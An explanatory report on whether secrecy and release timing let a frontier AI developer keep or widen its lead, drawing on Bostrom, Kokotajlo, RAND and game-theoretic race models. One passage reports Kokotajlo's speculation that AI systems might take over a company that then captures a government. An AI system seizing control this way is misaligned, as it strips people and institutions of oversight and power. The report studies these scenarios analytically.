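# Whether secrecy can sustain an AI developer's lead, and how the timing of deployment turns a lead into advantage

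## What a lead is, what can be kept secret, and what counts as deployment

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer's *capability lead* is how far its best system, released or not, surpasses its rivals' best. A *clock-time lead* is how long a rival needs to reach the leader's present position, and an *ideas lead* is the number of useful ideas the leader has and the rival lacks. The value of a lead depends a good deal on how much the developer keeps secret and when it puts the system to use. These two decisions are hard to separate because rivals have plenty to study once many people use a system.

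Measuring a developer's lead means counting its unreleased models as well as its released ones. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Delaney and Acharya (2025) noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that August that the public would not get the model for months. Anyone comparing only the products on sale that summer would have underrated OpenAI, and might have underrated its rivals too, since they also test models privately before selling them.

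### How a frontier model comes to be

Developers start with research into how to structure a model, which data to use and how to train on it. They then collect and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other material. During *pre-training*, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside a neural network. Those strengths are numbers called *weights*, and together they make up the model. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward it for good answers, testing it between rounds until it performs as they want. Finally, they connect the model to a chat interface, web search and other tools, and put the system to use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

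AI developers often delay releasing finished models. Delaney and Acharya write that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside the company before release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) put the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 at six months.

A developer can be ahead at any point in this chain. It may have finished its training run first, or it may have more chips, better data or better methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, reports that better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer one year ahead in methods alone could match its rivals with roughly a third of their computing power.

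Secrecy protects some of these advantages and is irrelevant to others. A rival that learns how the leader trains its models still has to obtain the chips. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which weighs the effects of publishing everything, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that if every developer had the same algorithms, the remaining differences in performance would come mainly from unequal access to computing power and data.

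### Four things a developer may try to hide

An earlier RAND report on protecting model weights describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who has the weights can run and adapt the model without repeating the research or paying for the training run. The weights form a discrete digital file, so a company can keep them on a small number of secured servers.

**Algorithmic secrets** are unpublished methods for training or running models better or more cheaply. They sit in code, internal documents, messages and people's heads, which makes them much harder to lock away than model weights. Some of the most valuable are also short. Experts at a 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, could leak through an overheard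 phone call. A thief who gets a method still needs chips, data and engineers to build a model with it. But the method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which will become outdated. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some methods give an advantage for weeks and others perhaps for years, depending on how soon someone else finds the same method or a better one.

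Every user of a model sees its outputs, whether text, code or images. A rival can examine them for clues to how the model works, and can also train its own model on them, a technique known as *distillation*. Distillation cannot by itself push past the state of the art, because the "student" model needs an existing "teacher" to imitate. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it can spread advanced capabilities even when the developer keeps the weights private. The policy researcher Miles Brundage writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that it seems hard to defend against distillation without making the product less useful.

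**The fact that a capability exists** can settle a rival's doubts about whether to try building it. Bostrom notes that being first to know that an important technology has become feasible is commercially valuable, and an announcement gives that knowledge away. Sometimes an announcement also reveals the idea behind the capability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count the concept of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, among the insights that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer.

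Companies nonetheless give away this last secret quite freely. OpenAI announced its mathematics result without releasing the model. Bostrom says openness can benefit a project by bringing it prestige and by helping it recruit researchers, who like to build a reputation.

The four secrets are linked, so disclosing one may reveal another. A rival with the weights can generate as many outputs as it likes and recover some of the methods used to build the model. Even a rival with only the outputs, or only published test scores and response times, can infer part of the design.

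### What each stage of deployment exposes

*Internal deployment* is use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without any outside access. *Limited release* gives access only to selected outside users. *Public release* gives access to anyone who signs up, pays or downloads the model. *Open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download, have their own row below because they expose far more than models that customers reach over the internet.

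| Stage | Weights | Algorithmic secrets | Outputs | Existence of the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Stay on company systems | Staff know them; outsiders have nothing to probe | Only staff see them | Secret unless the company or its staff disclose it |
| Limited release | Normally stay with the developer | Selected users can look for clues | Selected users see them, usually under contract | Selected users know, and word may spread |
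| Public release over the internet | Stay with the developer | Anyone can look for clues | Anyone can collect them, rivals included | Public |
| Public release of the weights | Anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall them | Anyone can study the weights for traces of the methods | Anyone can produce them without limit | Public |

The biggest change comes when outsiders first get access. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) write that outside use generates user reports, researchers' analyses, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors. They argue that internal use generates no such signals, and that information leaves the company only when the company chooses to disclose it. They have regulators in mind, and the claim is too strong for rivals because, as Brundage observes, people move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets with them.

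Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, went through the first two stages in early 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, dates the start of internal use to 24 February. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced that a limited set of partner organisations would use the model for defensive cybersecurity and that it would not make the model generally available. Its main stated reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it did not mention protecting a lead. Although Anthropic restricted access, the *System Card* gives the model's benchmark results at length. Rivals therefore learned roughly what the model could do, while the weights, most of the methods and nearly all of the outputs remained out of their reach.

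Writers disagree about what "internal deployment" covers. Stix and colleagues, like Kwon and Casper, use the term only for systems available exclusively within the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) extends it to any model that performs privileged tasks inside a lab, even if customers can use the same model. The wider definition makes sense for safety, because a model that writes a company's training code poses much the same risks whether or not it is also on sale. The narrower definition is more useful for studying secrecy, because rivals can study a model once it is on sale.

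Even so, a developer can do more with a released model than its customers can. Kwon and Casper describe companies using internal versions without the usual refusals, and letting internal systems access proprietary code and launch training runs. Customers get neither these versions nor this access.

### From capability to advantage

The central argument about secrecy and timing has four steps:

1. A capability yields an advantage only when someone uses it.
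2. Use brings revenue, data and faster research.
3. Use also informs rivals, and it informs them more as access widens.
4. A developer must therefore choose when to give up some secrecy in return for some advantage.

The first step is almost self-evident, but people often forget it when they treat the best test score as the whole of a lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, treats the quality of AI systems and the extent of their use as separate quantities that each affect output. A small exception to the first step is that an announcement alone can bring recruits and prestige.

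The second step combines returns that require different kinds of use. Revenue requires paying customers, and data on how the public uses a model requires releasing it to the public. Faster research requires only the company's own staff and enough chips to run the model for them. A developer can therefore speed up its research without giving outsiders access to the model, and if that return is large enough, most of the trade-off in the fourth step disappears. The disputed step is whether internal use alone provides a large enough return.

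Stix and colleagues argue that an AI company could gain more by keeping its best system for internal use than by selling access to it. They reason that researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable at such a company. If AI could take the company from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, it might advance so fast that revenue from selling access would seem trivial by comparison. If they are also right that the market may reward only the winner, selling the best system would equip the company's competitors. Delaney and Acharya reason the same way, and cite a coding assistant, trained on proprietary data, that Google reserves for its own engineers.

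Secrecy is hard to fund, because a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a system and sells nothing has to persuade investors to keep paying. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected capabilities to spread because of this commercial pressure, insiders who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting about capabilities. Still, of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. One participant suggested that a company could keep its strongest model internal, partly because others might distill it if it were released, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. The company would then earn revenue while exposing only the weaker models' outputs.

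All of these claims are still expectations, and the forecasts of twenty researchers show that informed people take internal-only use seriously but provide little evidence of whether it benefits the developer. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they found limited public evidence of what companies do internally. GPT-4's six months before release don't settle the question either, because developers also use such periods for safety testing and refinement. Much depends on how good the model is at research. If it saves engineers a few hours a week, selling access is probably still the main way to profit from it, but if it can do most of their work, using it internally may be more profitable.

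### Decisive advantages, and whose lead is at stake

Two terms describe leads well beyond a head start. A *decisive strategic advantage*, a concept from Bostrom's 2014 work, is a technological or other advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. A *decisive economic advantage*, Sytsma's term, is a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

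A company's lead over other companies differs from a country's lead over other countries, and the evidence often concerns only one of them. Sytsma, for instance, models two competing economic blocs, which can stand for single countries. His results do not automatically apply to companies in the same country, which may share investors, chip suppliers and a pool of engineers.

Measurements have the same limitation. In April 2026 the trade publication MeriTalk (2026) reported that, according to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, American and Chinese models had traded first place several times since early 2025, and in March the top American model was ahead by 2.7%. The leading company's lead over its nearest competitor was therefore at most 2.7% on that measure, and it may well have been smaller, because another American firm could have been closer than the best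 Chinese model. A percentage gap in performance also does not measure how many months the follower needs to close it.

The two leads can also shrink separately, because *diffusion*, the spread of a capability to rivals by any route, may or may not cross a border. An engineer who takes a training method from one Californian company to another can eliminate the first company's advantage without changing the American lead over China. If a foreign government steals the same method and passes it to its own developers, the national lead shrinks, but the American companies keep their positions relative to one another. The national lead also includes hardware, which would remain even if every algorithmic secret were lost. MeriTalk reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country.

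## Theory: whether hoarding ideas lengthens a lead, and when to release

Much of the debate about AI leads goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which has a chapter on whether a single project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world. Katja Grace summarised the chapter for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Bostrom's answer depends mainly on how the frontrunner's lead compares with the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In his historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A project six months ahead would finish a week-long takeoff before any other project began one. In a ten-year takeoff, several projects would be under way at once, and ideas would have time to spread between them. The frontrunner might still win, because if progress keeps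 accelerating, a project that starts slightly later can be far behind when the leader finishes.

Grace included a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies usually spread throughout the world, or at least throughout one side in a war. In his view, a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it usually sells or leases its technology because wider deployment makes it more useful. He thought a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. Grace herself doubted that developers would find it hard to choose between selling and hoarding, since one choice would probably be obviously better in the circumstances. She thought a lone inventor of writing, for example, should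 probably not have kept it to themselves to try to seize power alone.

In his 2017 paper on openness, Bostrom argued that publishing code and methods would make the last stage of the race closer, and that a leader in a close race cannot pause. Suppose a developer needs six more months to build and test safety controls after the rest of the system works, and a rival is one month behind. The developer can do that work only by giving up first place. A developer can therefore use a longer lead for caution as well as for profit.

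He also sketched a deliberately simple model in which an AI requires several key ideas and each researcher finds ideas at a constant rate. If nobody shares, a group must find every idea itself, and a large group's advantage multiplies with each idea required. For example, if a lone researcher has just under a 10% chance of finding any given idea in the time available, ten researchers working together have a 63% chance. The group is then about seven times as likely as the lone researcher to succeed if the AI requires one idea, and nearly 300 times as likely if it requires three. If everyone publishes, the winner only has to add the last idea to a shared pool, and a group's chances rise roughly in proportion to its size. Universal secrecy therefore favours the biggest developers, while a small developer with a single good idea does better when others publish.

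Bostrom considered a mixed policy of publishing early and going secret later. Ideas from long before the final stage would have spread by then anyway, so the developer would lose little by publishing them. But a developer that can go secret whenever it likes has not credibly promised to share anything, and it may find it harder to stop publishing than to start.

### Kokotajlo's argument for hoarding

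Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a lead could become decisive without a sudden takeoff. He accepted Christiano's forecast of a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but still put the chance that one AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo began with military history, comparing nations by Elo ratings, the chess measure under which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest nation would have outrated the entire world of 30 years earlier by at least 400 points. His main example was the Germany of 1939 sent back to 1910. He also pointed to the best fleets of 1850, which iron-hulled steamships had made obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world in the industrial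 era, and everything now moves 10 to 100 times faster, then a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough now.

Kokotajlo admitted he is not a historian, and the claim is shaky because Germany in 1939 depended on foreign oil and ore that the world of 1910 could not have supplied in the same quantities. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt more generally that the winner of a race to human-level AI could completely dominate the losers.

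Kokotajlo used a toy model to explain how one project could get so far ahead when the rest of the world makes more discoveries in total. In the model, each project chooses whether to publish or hoard each of its discoveries, and it can use its own private ideas plus all the public ones. The best-informed project is the one with the largest private hoard, however small its share of the world's research. Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, and the leader has hoarded 50 more and its nearest rival 40. The leader works with 1,050 ideas and the rival with 1,040. If research goes faster the more ideas a project has, the gap widens. The other projects together may know far more than the leader, but none of them can use all of that knowledge.

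Hoarding also requires that the ideas stay secret and that the project can afford not to sell them. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would be much the same in a faster world, so leaks might become somewhat more frequent but hardly 10 to 100 times more frequent. He noted that the Soviet Union took four more years to build its bomb despite having spies in the Manhattan Project. Britain tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, which he attributed to whole economies being leakier than AI projects.

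He pointed out that DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year. He thought a leading project could survive for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government.

The claim about money is weaker than the claim about leaks. When AI is expanding the economy very quickly, backers of a project with nothing to sell fall behind those of projects with revenue. A sum that buys the largest training run one year may not buy a competitive one three years later. Developers can partly avoid this by selling a model's answers while keeping its methods private.

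Kokotajlo himself raised the objection that other projects could form a coalition, share their research and deny it to the leader. Trade has a similar effect without any formal alliance, because a nation that refuses to sell its technology earns less and so innovates more slowly. He replied that coalitions to share AI research would be harder to form than trading blocs or embargoes, because AI progress depends more on rare, gifted individuals talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition could itself count as a project, so one project could still gain a decisive advantage.

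The first reply depends on ideas mattering more than chips. If chips matter more, a coalition could counter the leader just by refusing to sell it chips. The second reply concedes a lot, because if an alliance of most of the world's developers holds the advantage, no single company has won it through secrecy.

Kokotajlo finished with a scenario in which the leading companies "go quiet" and the frontrunner starts a year ahead. Leaks and sales cut the lead to six months, which he equated with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But he assumed progress would be 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, which makes six months equal to only 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

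### Why he withdrew it

Within a few months Kokotajlo noticed a more serious mistake, which he believed all his critics had missed. He had confused an ideas lead with a clock-time lead, as his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) explains.

Suppose a developer has hoarded 30 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains 100 ideas a year, it needs 0.3 years, or a little under four months, to reach the leader's present position. If research then speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, it needs only 0.03 years, or 11 days, to gain the same 30 ideas. Even if nothing leaks, the leader would then need to have hoarded 300 ideas to stay 0.3 years ahead.

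Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches the motorway three seconds after the first. Similarly, if all projects hoard everything and each one's speed depends on how much it knows, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in clock time stays the same.

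More realistically, the leader might make only 10% of its new discoveries itself and get the other 90% from public research. Public research then acts like a strong wind that supplies 90% of the front car's acceleration and pushes the car behind just as hard. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

He had originally argued that the lead needed for domination would shrink from 30 years to between 0.3 and 3, but had assumed that the leader's actual lead would stay the same length. He later concluded that keeping a 3-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

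However, the size of the hoard could change. The table below shows an imaginary developer that makes 30% of all discoveries and hoards each one for a time. Its one rival hoards nothing and gets the leader's ideas when they stop being secret. At the slowest pace, a secret lasts one year.

| Pace of research | New ideas a year | Lead needed, by Kokotajlo's conversion | Lead held if secrets still last a year | Lead held if secrets expire faster as research speeds up |
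|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 100 | 30 years | 0.3 years (30 ideas) | 0.3 years (30 ideas) |
| 10 times faster | 1,000 | 3 years | 0.3 years (300 ideas) | 0.03 years (30 ideas) |
| 100 times faster | 10,000 | 0.3 years | 0.3 years (3,000 ideas) | 0.003 years (30 ideas) |

The developer needs a lead of 3,000 ideas however fast research moves. Whether it can hoard that many depends on how its secrets get out. Departing staff and human spies work at human speed, so if they are the main threat, faster research lets the developer build a bigger hoard. But independent rediscovery speeds up along with research. If rivals make discoveries ten times as fast, a secret that used to last a year lasts about five weeks, so faster research doesn't enlarge the hoard.

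When a commenter on the review pressed the point about slow leaks, Kokotajlo agreed that they would help the leader, but he was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He predicted only that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in earlier periods of acceleration.

### What he still upheld

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, and that leads of this length are fairly common and could well occur in AI. But he gave up the argument that a developer had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years. He listed forces that might still lengthen a lead, such as lobbying for rules that hold back competitors, the attraction of a known leader for talent and investors, and data from a growing number of users. He wrote that these would have to be "very strong indeed" to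 overcome the shrinkage. The economic feedback in RAND's model of decisive economic advantage would be another such force.

He also guessed, without giving a calculation, that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. In the table, a developer with a 30% share gains that advantage only if research is 100 times faster and each secret still lasts a year. If research is only ten times faster, its secrets have to last ten years. The table is unfavorable to the leader in one respect, because it ignores any speed the leader gains from having more ideas to work with. Even so, his guess is right only if secrets are very durable or the leader's extra ideas greatly speed up its research, and a 30% share doesn't imply either.

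Christiano agreed with part of the conclusion. He thought a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war handily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he did not think the same of companies. The original argument combined the two cases, taking the 30-year lead from the history of nations and the tight secrecy from companies. A company can keep its methods secret more easily than a country can, but a company 30 years ahead starts with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth and no army, so it has much further to go than a nation with the same lead.

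Kokotajlo replied that small entities often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company that captured the American government through technologically enhanced lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", not one that went to war with the United States. He usually imagined this happening after AI systems had taken over the company. That is possible, but the count of ideas and the naval history have little bearing on it. His model does not address how long a lead such a company would need, which is a question about politics.

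### When to release

Most developers expect rivals to catch up eventually, and they have to decide when to start selling a model. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates what is at stake, though real values differ from one model to the next.

Suppose that rivals working unaided will match the model *L* months after it is finished. The developer releases it after *d* months. Rivals can then study and imitate it, and will match it *c* months after release if that comes sooner. They therefore catch up at month *L* or month *d* + *c*, whichever is earlier, and the developer's exclusive time on the market is the smaller of *c* and *L* − *d*.

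With *L* = 7 and *c* = 4, the results are:

| Months of waiting | Rivals arrive in month | Exclusive months on the market | Months the developer alone has the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The developer can wait three months without shortening its exclusive period on the market, and it gains three months of internal use that no rival can match. Each further month of waiting shortens the exclusive period by a month. The developer can wait *L* − *c* without losing any exclusivity, so it can wait longer when its model is easier to copy. If rivals could imitate the model in one month, the developer could wait six months, although its exclusive period would last only a month. If copying took six months, it could wait only one. Copying always takes some time, and Bostrom noted that the originator of an idea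 may enjoy an effective monopoly for a while even after publishing it, because others need time and effort to put it into practice.

A leak changes the answer by shortening *L*. Suppose a departing engineer takes a training method to a rival, which will now catch up unaided in five months instead of seven. The developer can now wait only one month without losing exclusive time. If it doesn't know about the leak and waits three months as planned, it gets two exclusive months instead of four. If it discovers the leak after two months, it should release at once, which gives it three exclusive months. If a leak cuts *L* to four months or less, any wait reduces exclusive time.

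Developers rarely know *L* in advance, which favours releasing earlier. If *L* is equally likely to be five or seven months, waiting three months gives an average of three months of exclusivity, while waiting one month gives four in either case. A developer that overestimates its own security will wait too long.

The calculation leaves out several disadvantages of waiting. During a three-month delay, the developer earns no revenue from the model, and it may need that money for its next training run. It also learns nothing from outside users. A rival may release a different model that customers prefer, which would make being the only seller of this one less valuable.

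Rivals also keep working while the developer waits, so they may have less left to copy by the time it releases. If *c* fell by half a month for every month of waiting, a three-month delay would leave two and a half exclusive months instead of four. Most of these omissions count against waiting. The main omission that favors waiting is faster research inside the company, which the table's last column counts only in months.

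A rival may not need a release to start catching up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of how it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### What rivals know about each other

Both *L* and *c* depend on how hard rivals try, which depends on how far behind they think they are. Economists and political scientists have studied this with models of races in which competitors can cut corners on safety to go faster.

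In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

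The result depends on what the teams know. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take big risks, while strong ones can be careful. When all capabilities are public, the leader skimps on safety if its margin over the second team is narrow, and takes no risk if the margin is at least *e*.

For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
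|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both cases. Private knowledge is safer than public knowledge in the first case but more dangerous in the second, where the teams are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than skill. When capabilities are private, the risk is high only if the winner is weak, which means every team must be weak, whereas a close second is enough when capabilities are public.

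*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing for a dangerous military technology, in which the better performer usually but not always wins. *Decisiveness* is the degree to which a small edge in performance raises the chance of winning, and it ranges from 0 (pure luck) to infinity (the better performer always wins). When decisiveness is high, public information is more dangerous than private information, as Armstrong and colleagues had found for bitter rivals. When it is lower, public information is safer, because states that discover a wide gap compete less, and states that discover a narrow one gain little by cutting corners. In one worked case with strong enmity, public information becomes the more dangerous kind when decisiveness rises above 6.

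Nobody has measured the decisiveness of AI development. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers must search a wide space of ideas. Training a larger version of a familiar kind of model seems closer to iteration, while looking for a new method seems closer to a wide search. If so, the case for hiding capabilities would be stronger when developers are racing to build larger versions of familiar models than when they are racing to find new methods.

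The historical examples are also mixed. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted, without proof, that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was far behind and built rapidly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The Soviet Union, a close rival, publicly demonstrated its capability by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite in January 1958. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and provoked no race. These cases show that each mechanism can occur, but they were picked to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence of which is more common.

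The models suggest that a developer can protect its lead by hiding it when it is narrow and revealing it when it is wide. A rival that learns it is close has the most to gain from speeding up, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. However, in an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind made players more willing to make unsafe moves, which sped them up but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. Revealing a wide lead could therefore make a rival more reckless instead of discouraging it.

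Rivals can also learn from what a developer discloses. Ding modelled a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. The warning helps others protect themselves, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress. In the model, an advanced laboratory keeps quiet more often because it has more to lose if the competitor speeds up.

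Suppose that 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and that the competitor speeds up only if it thinks the chance of facing an advanced one is at least 40%. Suppose also that an advanced laboratory loses twice as much as a less advanced one when the competitor speeds up, and that the benefit of issuing a warning is 1.4 times the less advanced laboratory's loss. If the competitor always sped up after a warning, no advanced laboratory would issue one, and the competitor would have no reason to respond. In equilibrium, the competitor speeds up after half of all warnings, and advanced laboratories warn less than half as often as less advanced ones.

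Ding's result applies only while the competitor still has a chance of catching up. If the competitor could not catch up, news of the lead would discourage it, and the advanced laboratory would have a reason to disclose the lead. The model also assumes that the warning reveals nothing directly about performance. Ding's motivating example, Claude Mythos Preview, violates this assumption because Anthropic published benchmark results alongside its warning.

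Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues conceded in a footnote that it can make trust harder to build. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance. Both face a growing risk of disaster once the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. If the risk is high enough, each firm can hold back in the expectation that the other will too. This restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. The temptation to speed up grows with the delay between building a system and deploying it.

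## Theory: an economic model of how deployment turns a lead into dominance

Keeping ideas secret does not by itself lengthen a lead measured in months, as Kokotajlo came to accept. A leader that hopes to stay ahead for years needs something else, and the obvious candidate is deployment. A system in use earns money, which buys chips, and gives its makers experience, which improves the next system. If these gains are large enough, a lead could grow even while rivals copy the technology.

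In his RAND report on decisive economic advantage, the economist Tobias Sytsma worked out when this would happen. He defines the advantage as a lead that keeps widening through feedback between AI capability, deployment and investment. A leader only 10% richer than its rival may therefore have one, while a leader with ten times its rival's income does not if the gap is shrinking. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, the term does not imply that the leader could dominate the world. Sytsma leaves open whether economic advantage would lead to political or military power, and he accepts that a large outside shock could end the advantage.

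### Three gaps

The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in the quality of their technology. The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how widely they use AI, and the hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in the chips, data centres and electricity they have to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's, so 0 means equality, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 1.39 means four times as much.

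If investment moves quickly to wherever it earns most and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is Δy = Δx + Δz, so a leader with a twofold advantage in both technology and deployment has four times the follower's income. If investment moves slowly, the income gap takes years to reach that size.

| Gap | Change per year | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | φ + λx·Δx + β·Δz | A head start, copying or self-improvement, and learning from deployment |
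| Deployment | ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·(Δz − Δh) | A head start, better technology, catch-up by the follower, and shortage of hardware |
| Hardware | ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh | A head start, investment out of extra income, and catch-up by the follower |

The τ term applies only when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap. In that case the leader also learns only from the AI it can run, so Δh replaces Δz in the technology equation.

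The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent outside advantages that widen the gaps for a few months and then fade. The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative value means that the gap closes, and at −0.15 it halves in a little under five years. In Sytsma's simulations, λz and λh are always negative, but λx can also be positive, which means that better AI helps the leader build better AI faster than the follower can copy it. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

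The remaining terms link the gaps to one another. β measures how much the leader learns from deployment, ρ measures how strongly better technology widens deployment, and μ measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware.

### When a lead grows by itself

Suppose that λx is negative, so rivals do catch up when nothing else is going on, and that hardware is plentiful. To stop the technology gap from shrinking, learning must offset copying, which takes a deployment gap at least −λx/β times as large as the technology gap. A technology gap can in turn sustain a deployment gap ρ/(−λz) times its own size. If the deployment gap it sustains is larger than the one it needs, both gaps grow. Rearranging gives the condition for divergence:

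βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. Deployment improves the technology, and better technology spreads further.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can deploy only as much AI as it has chips to run. The hardware gap then takes the place of the deployment gap, and its size depends on how much of the leader's extra income goes into new hardware. With fast-moving investment, the same reasoning gives:

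βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here the leader's income pays for hardware that the follower cannot afford. Running more AI on that hardware improves the technology, which raises the leader's income again. ρ drops out of the condition because a better model cannot spread further without more chips. If investment adjusts slowly, the condition is more complicated, but the feedback loop is the same.

Neither condition requires self-improving AI. If λx is positive, the lead grows for almost all the values Sytsma considers for the other terms.

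### Where secrecy and delay come in

Nothing in the equations represents secrecy or a release date, but it is fairly clear which terms each would affect. Leaks, distillation and published methods make λx more negative, and secrecy moves it back towards zero. Holding a model back weakens β, because the developer learns less from users, and ρ, because a better model does little to widen deployment if few people can use it. The developer also loses income that it could have spent on hardware. But a developer that uses the model privately to speed up its own research would raise λx.

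Sytsma's "stable gap" case, one of four illustrative settings, shows how these effects compare. In it, hardware is scarce, all three λ terms are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The first row below uses his values. The other two rows are illustrations that change only λx and β.

| Case | λx | β | βμ | λx(λh + μ) | Long-run change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.015 | Closes by about 2% a year |
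| Slower diffusion | −0.08 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.008 | Widens by about 1% a year |
| Slower diffusion, half the learning | −0.08 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.008 | Closes by about 2% a year |

Cutting diffusion by almost half turns a shrinking lead into a self-reinforcing one, but the lead would grow so slowly that it would take a long time for anyone to notice. A leader with twice the follower's income would have about 2.35 times as much after 20 years, and would need roughly 180 years to reach a hundred times the follower's income.

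If the developer achieved this secrecy by holding models back, and so learned half as much from deployment, its lead would close almost as fast as before. With the slower diffusion, the lead grows only if β stays above 0.16, so losing a fifth of its learning would stop the growth. A drop in μ from 0.05 to 0.04 would also stop it.

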